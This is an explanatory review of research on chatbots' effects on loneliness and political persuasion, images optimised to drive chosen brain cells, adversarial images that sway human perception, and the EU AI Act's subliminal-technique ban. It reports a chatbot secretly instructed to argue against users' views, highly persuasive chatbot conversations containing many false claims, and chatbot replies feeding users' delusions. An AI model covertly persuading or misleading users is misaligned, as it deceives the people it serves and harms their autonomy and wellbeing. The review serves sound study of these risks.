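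After adjusting for time spent, the team estimated that the voice versions lowered loneliness by 0.03 to 0.04 compared with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 compared with a free choice of topic. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not.

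*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to answering that question. The study randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group met others in person more often. Mood and general well-being did not differ detectably between the groups.

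The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that without it they asked friends or colleagues for help. The small rise in loneliness from using AI may therefore come from replacing those conversations more than from the wording of the replies.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested how the style of a language model's replies affects users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by measured amounts. The warmer versions used humour, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

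At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Their attachment grew even as their enjoyment faded. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health.

Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. If other features of language behave the same way, a search for more effective text could not keep strengthening the effect on readers just by adding more of whatever worked at first.

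Four weeks may be too short to detect some harms. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The study was not a randomised trial, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. A chatbot can also help slightly. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial, a wellness app reduced students' loneliness by about 0.03 standard deviations.

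### How much optimisation adds to persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different kinds of optimisation add to the effect of text. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average persuasive conversation moved them by 9.4 percentage points compared with people who had no such conversation.

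The most direct attempt at optimisation used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table compares this method with others.

| Change | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
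| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Hackenburg's team estimated that the best combination would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. By that estimate, optimisation made the text about 70% more persuasive than the average conversation. That is a large gain for a political campaign, but the individual gains were not additive, and none was a sudden jump. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, so another 10 points would require roughly two million times as much computing power.

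Personalisation added little to the models' persuasiveness. However, the models had only basic details about each person and a short statement of their views, far less than a chatbot could learn over months. In the most persuasive conversations, about 30% of the factual claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than people. Their average effect was 0.203 on the researchers' scale, about 50% more than the 0.135 for human persuasion.

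Changing what people do could matter more than changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The effect was strongest among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot mostly persuaded them to act on views they already held. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

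In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

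The hidden arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason the hidden arguments had so little effect was that 40% of the people assigned to the secretly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Someone who wants to harm readers with text would likewise need people to encounter it and keep reading.

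### Single messages and months of conversation

Nobody seems to have found a passage of text that incapacitates its readers. The nearest cases are the reported faints at readings of "Guts" and the woman in Dallas who had seizures after hearing recorded sermons. Both involved spoken words and seem to have depended on a particular susceptibility or setting. A 200-word political message written by AI shifts the average reader's opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

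Fewer than 4% of participants in the 2025 persuasion experiments dropped out after being assigned to a group, so the conversations can't have incapacitated many people. Hundreds of millions of people also read chatbot replies every week, and if a common reply reliably made readers collapse, it would be hard to miss. But companies train chatbots to please and help people, so this is weaker evidence about what a deliberate search for harmful text might find.

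Chatbot-related delusions involve a different process, in which the harm comes through what the person believes. This makes them a borderline case of a cognitive hazard. The harm usually builds up over many messages that respond to one person's ideas, and there is no evidence that sending one of those messages to a stranger would have the same effect. Although the effect is slow, it can be severe, since a delusion can lead to suicide or violence.

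The person can close the chat at any time but may no longer want to, because the delusion gives them a reason to continue. The delay gives relatives, doctors and the company time to intervene if they know what is happening. In Aquilina's case, the parents found the three months of messages only after they confiscated their daughter's phone.

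## Images designed to drive chosen brain cells

Companies train chatbots on people's reactions to text, but researchers can also optimise images using recordings of brain activity. Since 2019, neuroscientists have designed images that make chosen neurons in monkeys and mice fire more strongly than ordinary pictures usually do. Similar experiments on people have had weaker effects, perhaps partly because scanners and scalp electrodes record brain activity much less precisely than electrodes inside the brain.

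### How the search works

Researchers usually build a brain-encoding model for vision from a neural network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. They record an animal's or a person's brain responses to thousands of pictures, then fit a formula that converts the network's internal activity into those responses. The model can then predict the response to a picture the subject has never seen.

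To design a picture, researchers specify the response they want and search for an image that should produce it:

choose the image *x* that makes |*R*(*x*) − *T*| as small as possible.

*R*(*x*) is the list of responses the model predicts for image *x*, *T* is the list of target responses, and the bars mean the distance between the two lists. Suppose researchers want one neuron to fire 10 times a second and another 50 times. If the model predicts 12 and 30 for the first image and 14 and 47 for the second, the distance to the target is about 20 for the first and 5 for the second, so the search continues from the second image. To make a neuron fire as much as possible, researchers can set its target impossibly high.

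A computer can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the model's prediction, so it can improve the whole image at every step. Researchers can't do this calculation for a living brain. They can only show it pictures and measure its responses. In closed-loop optimisation, they use those responses to choose the next pictures. Some experiments repeat this loop hundreds of times. Others complete it once, with researchers recording responses, fitting a model to them and testing the model's best pictures on the same brain.

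### The first experiments, in 2019

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so researchers measure a neuron's response in spikes per second. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that helps the animals recognise objects.

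The team used the neuron's responses to guide the search for images, without modelling the brain. An image-generating network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. Each experiment began with 40 random textures. In every later round, the team kept the ten lists whose pictures had made the neuron fire most, and made 30 new ones by mixing and slightly altering the earlier lists. A session lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 rounds.

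The pictures became more effective in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. Each monkey's average gain was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. The best evolved picture had a significantly stronger effect than the best natural one in 24 experiments, and the natural picture had a significantly stronger effect in one. The other 21 comparisons were inconclusive.

Some evolved pictures looked like distorted versions of things the neuron already responded to. For a neuron that responded best to photographs of monkeys' heads and torsos, the search produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots. Other evolved pictures matched no obvious category. The generator made only pictures with the general statistics of photographs, which kept the search away from the grey static that makes up nearly all possible images. The search would also have missed any effective picture that the generator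 couldn't make.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) instead used an encoding model. On the first day, they recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice while the mice viewed about 5,000 photographs. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses and computed the picture that should most excite each of 150 neurons. They showed these pictures to the same mice over the following days.

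In one mouse, the team compared the computed pictures with the best of 5,000 new photographs. The computed picture produced the stronger response in 102 of 150 neurons, significantly so in 62, while the photograph did significantly better in 11. On average, only about two in 5,000 photographs, cropped to match the computed picture, produced at least three-quarters of the response to it. The best photographs looked strikingly like the computed pictures, so the computed pictures were stronger versions of something that already occurs in natural scenes.

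In the third experiment, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a model to design pictures for V4, an intermediate stage of the monkey visual system. According to *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023), the model could control the firing of a group of recording sites together and, to some extent, separately.

### Subtle changes to ordinary photographs

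All three experiments built pictures from scratch. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), including DiCarlo, instead made small changes to ordinary photographs in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They tried to raise activity at chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex without changing activity at neighbouring sites. Each site was a single electrode, which usually picked up signals from several neurons.

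Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the team showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs, twice each, and recorded the responses. Overnight, the team fitted a neural network to the responses at about ten of the most reliable sites, then used it to alter a new set of photographs in thousands of tiny steps. The search favoured alterations predicted to push activity in the intended direction and penalised predicted changes at other sites once they passed a set limit. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs in random order, about 40 times each. Every picture appeared for a tenth of a second.

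The altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals, but they strongly changed how the neurons fired. The table shows three sites that the team targeted one at a time. A standard deviation here measures how much a site's response normally varies from picture to picture. Four standard deviations cover roughly the full range from a site's weakest ordinary response to its strongest.

| Site | Spikes per second, original photographs | Average spikes per second, altered photographs | Average shift in standard deviations |
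|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| Second | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| Third | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5 |

At the first site, the average response to the altered photographs was 75% higher than the strongest response to any original. At the second it was 13% higher, and at the third it fell within the range of responses to the originals. There were only 50 originals, so another unaltered photograph might have driven the sites harder than any of these did.

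In a more general test, the team tried to raise activity at chosen combinations of sites together. Across four experiments in three monkeys, the average shift in the intended direction was about 2.7 standard deviations, or two-thirds of the ordinary range. The unintended change was about 40% as large. In three of the four experiments, eight of the ten combinations were those the model had rated easiest, so the average shift for randomly chosen combinations may be smaller.

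The model predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the team found. Its predicted shifts averaged roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on the combination. It was better at predicting which combinations would be easier to control. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that each monkey's brain has peculiarities that the network can't capture, that the network is a flawed model of vision in general, or that they did not match it accurately enough to the recorded sites.

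They tested the last explanation in a simulation, with a computer network of the same design as the model in place of the monkey. Even with far more training pictures, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was only a fifth of what the model predicted. Small errors in fitting a model can therefore become large ones when a search relies on it.

### Why one change does not fit every picture

The team also asked whether a single fixed change could work on any picture, the way tinted glasses alter every view. The model predicted that it could not. As the researchers made the changes to 50 photographs more alike, the predicted effect shrank and eventually disappeared. They did not test this in monkeys, and the model's other predictions were only partly accurate, so the question is still open.

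If the prediction is right, one faint pattern laid over everything a person watches could not control chosen neurons precisely. Precise control would require knowing each picture in advance, or altering it just before the viewer saw it.

Gaziv and colleagues tested conditions closer to everyday vision. They divided each of twelve scenes into eight cropped views and showed each view for about 0.18 seconds, roughly as long as the eyes rest on one spot. The average shift was 2.9 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 they found with separate photographs. But they chose the views and their order, so they could prepare every change beforehand. If a monkey were looking around freely, a device would have to calculate the changes as fast as the monkey moved its eyes.

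The prediction applies only to changes added to other pictures. A single complete picture can still strongly excite a neuron, as the 2019 experiments showed.

Each model also covered only about ten sites in one monkey, in an area with roughly 10 million neurons. A picture designed for those sites may not have the same effect in another animal. Individual differences matter even for predicting responses to ordinary photographs. In *AVM*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2025) predicted mouse neurons' responses more accurately when each mouse had its own small adjustable component than when all the mice shared one.

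### Experiments on people

Gu and colleagues scanned six people with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. To choose the images, they used encoding models of eight other people, who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs in a scanner. From a pool of 72,000 photographs, they picked 40 that the models predicted would most excite an area that responds to faces and 40 predicted to produce an average response. They did the same for areas that respond to bodies and to written words. They also used an image generator to make synthetic pictures for the same purposes.

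In all three areas, the pictures predicted to produce the most activity evoked stronger responses than the average ones, even though the models were based on other people's brains. But the synthetic pictures did not evoke stronger responses than the best photographs in any of these areas, and they did worse in the word area, probably because the generator couldn't produce readable text. They outperformed the photographs only in two related areas, one for faces and one for bodies.

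The researchers then fitted a model to each volunteer and scanned everyone again, this time targeting only the face area. Synthetic pictures designed for a volunteer's own brain evoked stronger responses in three neighbouring face areas than pictures designed for other volunteers, but in the target area the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing photographs for each person had no clear benefit. Each personal model had only about 2% as much data as the original models, so longer scanning might produce a larger effect.

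Volunteers also responded quite differently to the same picture. Correlations between two people's responses ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 1 would mean a perfect match. A picture optimised for one person may therefore have a much weaker effect on someone else.

The effects of chosen sentences can also carry over to new people. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) measured brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They used the language model GPT2-XL to build a model that predicted how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. According to EL Gazette, a magazine for English-language teachers, they then searched a collection of 1.8 million sentences and chose 250 to evoke strong responses and 250 to evoke weak ones.

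Both sets of sentences had the intended effect in people whose scans the team had not used to build the model. Tuckute and colleagues found that the strength of the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. "Suppressing" the language areas means that a sentence evokes little activity in them, not that it stops the reader from understanding language. Because the team selected the sentences from an existing collection, the study doesn't show how much further newly written text could push the response.

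The most recent human study, *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), used EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. It used the search formula with a similarity score instead of a distance. Many of the tests used an encoding model instead of a real brain. For ten people in an existing dataset, the best model's predictions had an average correlation of about 0.34 with the real recordings. That is close to the highest score possible with such noisy recordings, which was conservatively estimated at only 0.39.

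The team also ran a live experiment with ten volunteers. Each memorised a picture, and the system used their EEG to steer later pictures towards it. Over ten rounds, the volunteers rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the one they had memorised. The system's similarity scores correlated with their ratings, but this analysis covers only six people. The researchers excluded the other four because of poor recordings, and the study materials give no numerical threshold for exclusion.

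In a separate task, the system searched for pictures that would make people feel happier. On a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), average ratings of the pictures rose from 0.45 to 0.60, a modest change in reported feeling. The system learned which pictures the volunteers found cheerful from their own ratings, not from EEG, so the result does not show that a computer can use brain recordings to control emotions.

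### What the models can and cannot predict

Images chosen using a model of the brain may exploit the model's errors without affecting the brain itself. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) examined this problem in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, using models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. They fitted the models to existing brain scans of four people, then searched for image changes too faint for people to see that greatly altered the predicted brain response (adversarial perturbations).

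One such change to a photograph moved a model's predicted response for a face area of the brain well outside the expected range. Random noise of the same strength had little or no effect. But a change that disrupted one standard model usually did little to the others, although all predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. If the changes had exploited a real feature of the brain, they should have worked on most of the models. Nobody viewed the altered pictures in a scanner, so their effect on real brains is unknown.

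It took larger changes to an image to alter the predictions of robust networks, which are trained to resist small ones. These larger changes transferred better to other models and made more visual sense. For example, a picture designed to excite a face area looked more like a face. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network, which may help explain why their alterations worked in living monkeys.

Newer encoding models cover much more of the brain. The technology company Meta entered one in a 2025 competition to predict brain responses to films and beat 262 other teams (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, *TRIBE*, 2025). The model takes in video, sound and text together, which improves its predictions in areas that combine information from several senses.

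Its successor, TRIBE v2, appears in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). The Meta team used more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people, training the model on 25 people and keeping the rest for testing. TRIBE v2 correctly predicted which brain areas would respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. Its accuracy improved as the team added training data, with no sign of levelling off. An hour or less of scans from a new person helped the model predict that person's responses.

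In the test with the clearest recordings, the correlation between the model's predictions and the group's average response was near 0.4, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Much of the rest may be noise, because the model predicted the group average about twice as well as a typical person's scan did. *RABBiT* (2026) presents a newer model for speech, which predicted some responses to spoken stories better than TRIBE v2 did. TRIBE v2 normally also uses video, which these stories did not have.

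Meta has released TRIBE v2 for anyone to download. The team used it only to predict responses, but someone could put it into the search formula to design stimuli. Its main limitation for that purpose is that it can't represent the gamma rhythms, of 30 or more cycles a second, that distinguish the images most likely to trigger seizures. It makes only one prediction per second, and the blood-oxygen signal it predicts peaks about five seconds after a picture appears. A search could therefore raise the predicted activity without affecting the gamma rhythms.

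### Neurons, experiences and harm

Making a neuron fire, changing what someone experiences and injuring them are different results, and most of these studies measured only the first or its equivalent in a scanner:

| Study | Subjects | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ponce and colleagues | Six monkeys | Firing of neurons |
| Walker and colleagues | Five mice | Activity of neurons |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Three monkeys | Firing at chosen sites |
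| Gu and colleagues | Six people | Response of brain areas |
| Tuckute and colleagues | People new to the model | Response of language areas |
| McNeal and Ratan Murty | Models of four people's scans | Predicted response only |
| Li and colleagues | Ten people | EEG, and ratings of similarity and emotion |

Only Li and colleagues tried to change how people said they felt, and none of the studies set out to measure harm.

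A large change in neurons' firing need not produce a large change in experience. The photographs that raised one site's firing to 514 spikes per second looked almost normal to the researchers. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different patterns of activity in this area may correspond to nearly the same perception. They did not test what the monkeys saw or how they behaved. Other experiments show that altered images can change people's judgements.

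Stronger activity across the whole brain does not reliably predict behaviour either. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) used one of Meta's TRIBE models to estimate how strongly each second of a video would activate the cortex. These estimates did not predict which moments viewers replayed most. The study did not test recordings of the viewers' actual brain activity, which might be a better guide.

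To change an emotion in this way, researchers would need to know which neurons to target and what response to aim for. In a university press release republished by Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan said that such knowledge could one day help to treat disorders such as depression, "if we had a good model" of the neurons involved. His team next aimed to model the inferior temporal cortex, which sends signals to the amygdala, a brain region that processes emotion. Gaziv and colleagues have since controlled small groups of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, but did not record from the amygdala or test whether the pictures affected the monkeys' emotions.

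## Images altered to change what people see

Brain recordings can't show what a person sees, so since 2018 other researchers have asked volunteers what they see in pictures made to fool neural networks. The researchers measured whether the volunteers' answers moved in the same direction as the networks' answers.

### How a small change fools a network

A neural network that recognises objects gives each picture a probability for every category it knows, such as 95% for an elephant and 1% for a clock. To make an adversarial perturbation, a computer adjusts the pixels step by step, as in the searches that used brain-encoding models, but towards a wrong answer:

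choose the change *δ* that makes *P*(clock | *x* + *δ*) as large as possible, with no colour value changing by more than *ε*.

Here *x* is the original picture and *P* is the probability that the network assigns to "clock". Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, and most people would not notice a change of 2. The altered picture still looks like an elephant to them, but the network may assign "clock" a probability close to 1.

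Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that a picture altered to fool one neural network often fools others with a different design or different training. A picture that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth. This led researchers to wonder whether the human brain might share the same weakness.

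There were also reasons to doubt that these images would affect people. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so it would miss much of a faint pattern spread across a picture. The visual cortex has far more feedback connections than feedforward ones, while the networks in these experiments had no feedback. Researchers also had to search for the alterations using only networks and hope that the results would transfer to people.

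### Very brief displays

To make the changes more likely to affect people, Elsayed's team searched for ones that fooled ten networks at once, after blurring the pictures roughly as the eye does. The 38 volunteers saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns to limit further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The changes were large enough to notice (up to 40 levels out of 255), but a person with time to look would still have recognised the original object.

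In one test, volunteers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw a picture of an aeroplane that the team had altered towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted animal significantly more often than the 50% expected if the change had no effect. The effect was strongest when the choice was between a spider and a snake.

In another test, people could choose the correct answer, and they made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on control pictures that had the same change applied upside down. Flipping the change keeps its strength but stops it matching the picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with this design, also on 38 people, in which the altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95%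 confidence interval) compared with the control.

The short display mattered because people made mistakes at that speed even with unaltered pictures, so a weak influence could change their answers. When about 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they got 13.5% wrong with the altered pictures and 8.9% wrong with the control. The alterations may simply have hidden useful details in some pictures.

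### Guessing what a machine would say

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess how a machine will label an image that looks like nonsense. Many of their images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob that it labelled a bagel.

In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a random alternative. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who beat chance, which was about 90% in several experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement instead:

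| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight images to match to a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine choices | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73% | 50% |
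| Altered three-dimensional objects, two labels | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, a person who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as beating chance. By that measure, 88% of people beat chance, but nobody agreed with the network on a majority of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network depends on which other labels they are offered. In one example, the network's label for a pattern containing a glowing orange curve was "volcano". People had little basis for choosing that label when the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all have a similar glowing shape. For ten images with similarly well-matched alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

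People therefore seem to have made sensible guesses from colour and shape. In most of these experiments they were trying to predict a machine's mistake, so a correct answer doesn't mean they made the same mistake themselves.

### Subtle changes with unlimited time

Veerabadran's team tested whether much smaller changes could influence people who could look for as long as they liked. Each volunteer saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The changes shifted each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels from the original. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

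| Original photograph | The two versions | Choices above the 50% chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | One altered to be more cat-like, one to be less | 3 to 5 points |
| Something other than a cat | One altered towards "cat", one with the same change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else again, such as an omelette | One altered towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The third experiment is the most convincing because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. If they had been picking the sharper or more distorted version, they would have picked the same one whether the question was about cats or trucks.

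Even the smallest change affected people's choices. In the third experiment, people chose the targeted version 52% of the time when no value had changed by more than 2 levels. A network that the team had not used in the search chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny, and the experiment could detect it only because they had almost no other basis for choosing.

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that volunteers typically felt their choice was arbitrary. They still saw the original object clearly. People asked simply to classify single altered pictures made few mistakes, even with the largest changes.

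Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person could become reliable across a large population. But they tested only whether pictures looked more like certain objects. No one yet knows whether the same method could make a politician look more trustworthy. Even if it could, a real voter would have many stronger reasons for choosing a candidate.

### Larger effects from robust networks

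The strongest results come from robust networks, which resist adversarial perturbations. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used them to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. Online volunteers saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose one of the nine names, so guessing would be correct about 11% of the time.

The team limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each colour value. It measured the distance between two pictures as

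distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their colour values).

Each picture had 150,528 colour values, ranging from 0 to 1. The largest changes in the main experiments moved a picture a distance of 30 from the original, while two ordinary photographs were typically about 130 apart. A distance of 30 is an average (root-mean-square) change of about 20 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the changes were modest but not hidden.

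At that distance, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular wrong animal, volunteers named it 60% of the time. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, didn't work either. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where volunteers named the target 55% of the time.

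It is debatable whether these volunteers were fooled. A change of this size can add recognisable features of a frog to a picture of a dog, so someone who answers "frog" may be describing what the picture now shows. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. But that is still brief, and someone with more time, who could use any words instead of choosing from nine names, might have described a strange mixture of the two animals.

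Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby pictures "wormholes" between perceptions. They don't know whether every picture has one, or how many work on everybody. They also warn that the method could help malicious people disrupt others' perception without their consent.

### Why robust networks transfer better

An ordinary network can rely on any pattern that helps it label its training pictures, including faint textures that people ignore. Altering those textures is often the quickest way to change the label it gives a picture, which is why the changes look like noise.

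Adversarial training removes this shortcut. At each step, a computer finds a small change to an image that confuses the network, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Small changes can always overwrite faint textures, so the network has to depend on features that take a larger change to alter, such as the outline of a head or the pattern of a coat. People use those features too, so changing them can affect both people and the network.

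The most effective network in the 2023 study had been trained to resist changes with a distance of 3. A network trained against changes of 1 had much less effect on people, and one trained against changes of 10 needed slightly larger changes to begin influencing them. It took changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a similar robust network.

*Foveation* (2026) describes experiments by Harrington and Deza, who compared images from robust networks with images that imitate human peripheral vision, which merges nearby details into texture. People made the same kinds of recognition errors with both. The brain may therefore discard some of the same fine detail that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore.

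### Where people and robust networks disagree

Robust networks still don't classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images that pairs of these networks classified differently, each with high confidence. For example, one network might classify an image as a lion and the other as a race car. The team asked 60 people to choose between the two answers.

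Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every answer matched one network in the pair and contradicted the other. But a network that responded to the images as people do would have scored about 86%, according to the team's simulations. The majority view of other volunteers also predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the images were not simply too vague.

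The team then tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. The networks' responses matched those of individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Adversarial training controls how a network responds to images close to ordinary photographs, and these images were not kept that close. A search that moves far from ordinary photographs may therefore find images that affect the network but not people.

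An obvious change to an image can also fool machines while leaving people largely unaffected. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers laid geometric patterns over photographs, using settings that had been among the most effective at fooling some networks. Six volunteers, choosing from ten categories, still identified the object more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

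None of this rules out the possibility, mentioned by Reznik and colleagues, that each person's visual system has its own weaknesses. These would remain hidden because researchers can't run thousands of search steps on one viewer.

### Images for particular viewers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, took a small step towards searching for such differences. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits and collected answers from 246 people. Adjusting a network to each person's answers made its predictions about 5 percentage points more accurate than adjusting it to the whole group.

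The team then recruited 18 more people and tried to make images that two of them would read differently, such as a digit that one would call a 3 and the other a 5. The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often on these personalised images than on images that were not personalised. When they split, each person saw the digit meant for them about 12 points more often. These gains are modest. The team used hundreds of answers per person, and the images were already hard to read.

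The same technique can also help people identify images correctly. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robust networks to strengthen the features that distinguish similar categories, such as species of moth or types of skin lesion. Beginners practised on these enhanced pictures, starting with easy ones and getting less enhancement over time. When they were later tested on unaltered pictures, their margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than that of beginners who had practised normally, and their training had taken 20% to 23% less time.

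The subtle changes in Veerabadran's experiments are very weak illusions compared with ordinary visual ones. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes still patterns that seem to rotate and identical grey squares that look different because one seems to be in shadow. Most people see such illusions easily, even with unlimited time to look, and no computer search was needed to find them.

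### Old claims about subliminal messages

The idea that hidden signals can control people is much older than neural networks. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. The claim alarmed the public, but Vicary had fabricated the result, and in 1962 he admitted he had too little data to support it.

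Later experiments found much weaker effects. In 2006 Karremans and colleagues found that briefly flashing the name of a soft drink made volunteers more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. In 1991 Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help tapes with hidden messages, some of which carried the wrong label. The messages had no detectable effect, but many listeners believed they had improved in whatever way the label promised.

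A subliminal message appears too briefly or too faintly for a person to notice it. An adversarial perturbation can stay on the screen for as long as the person looks, but it seems to be meaningless noise. Both can slightly bias a choice when a person has little reason to prefer either option. This effect is much weaker than the one Vicary claimed, in which a hidden command makes people go and buy popcorn.

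### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI that rely on subliminal techniques. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, divides the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must apply:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
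- This is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else.

The European Commission first proposed a rule that covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulation and deception, which could include some persuasion by chatbots. The final text also covers harmful effects that nobody intended.

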